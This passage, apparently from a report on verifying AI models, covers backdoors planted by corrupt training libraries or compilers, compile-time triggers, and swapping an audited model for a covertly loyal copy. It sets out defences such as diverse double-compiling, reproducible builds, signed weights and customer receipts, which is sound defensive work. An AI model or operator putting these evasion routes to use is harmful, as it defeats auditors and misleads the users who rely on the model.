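Training software has the same weakness. If a corrupt library plants a backdoor in every model it trains, an auditor who repeats the run with the same library gets identical weights, and so do all 20 companies in a split training run. A secure chip will attest that it ran the agreed program, because everybody agreed on the corrupt version. The trainer may be honest and unaware of the backdoor.

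David A. Wheeler worked out a reply to Thompson, called diverse double-compiling, and set it out in his 2009 dissertation. To test a suspect compiler that supposedly came from translating its own source code, a person does the following:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. This gives a second version of the suspect compiler, which should do the same job but consists of different machine instructions.
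2. Use this second version to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the two files are identical. If it contains Thompson's trick, they differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick. The unrelated compiler can be slow or even have other backdoors, as long as they don't affect this test.

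The method requires reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same file. Any number of people can then build the training software independently and compare hashes. As with a verified training run, though, a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code.

This is difficult for machine learning. The software is enormous, and Nvidia keeps the source code of some important libraries secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them. A client could instead have someone repeat the training with separately written software on another manufacturer's chips. The results would have to match exactly, and the controlled-rounding experiments achieved that only between different Nvidia chips.

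### Backdoors added after training

A trained network usually goes through another compiler, which turns it into fast instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet* (2022), Eleanor Clifford, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a backdoor at this stage. Nobody can find it by checking the data, the training run or the original weights, because it is added after all of them. To close this gap, several parties could compile the verified weights with independently built compilers and compare the results.

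Reproducible builds don't stop every attack of this kind. In 2025, Simin Chen and colleagues made models whose triggers worked only after compilation. The attack relies on tiny numerical differences that compilers introduce even when nobody has tampered with them. Independent builds would match and contain the same backdoor. A verified run with a safe specification would help, since honest training is unlikely to produce such a model. Inspectors should also examine the compiled version as well as the original.

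### Serving a different model

An owner can verify and audit one model and then serve another. Forethought calls the weakest level of protection "Plan C": the company audits its model but doesn't reliably prevent anyone from swapping it afterwards. The author suspected in January 2026 that the leading AI companies were in this situation. An attacker would then have little need to poison data, because it would be easier to fine-tune a separate copy to be loyal and put it in place of the audited one.

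"Plan B" adds reliable protection against swaps, and "Plan A" also adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Forethought expects Plan B won't be enough in the end, but thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic.

Signing the weights would close much of this gap. After the checks, the auditors sign a hash of the model, and the servers load only files with a valid signature. Whoever controls the signing key can approve a swap, so it makes sense to require signatures from several people who don't work for each other. The signature should also cover the compiled version and the hidden instructions a company puts before every conversation. Forethought counts a change to these instructions as a swap too, since a prompt alone could make a model loyal.

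People who download a model can check the signature themselves, but people who send questions to a company's servers can't see which file the server is running. They would need an attestation from a secure chip on the server, and even then they would have to trust the chip.

It would be better to check answers that real customers received than to send test questions, because the company could give auditors the verified model and send only certain customers to the other one. If the company records the settings and random numbers used for each answer, an auditor with the verified weights can run the same question again and compare the results. As with replayed training steps, a small random sample would probably catch a company that altered hundreds of answers, but not one that altered a single answer.

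A dishonest company would leave the altered answers out of its records. To prevent this, each customer could get a signed receipt with every answer and send a few of the receipts to the auditor, who would notice if any had no matching entry in the company's records.
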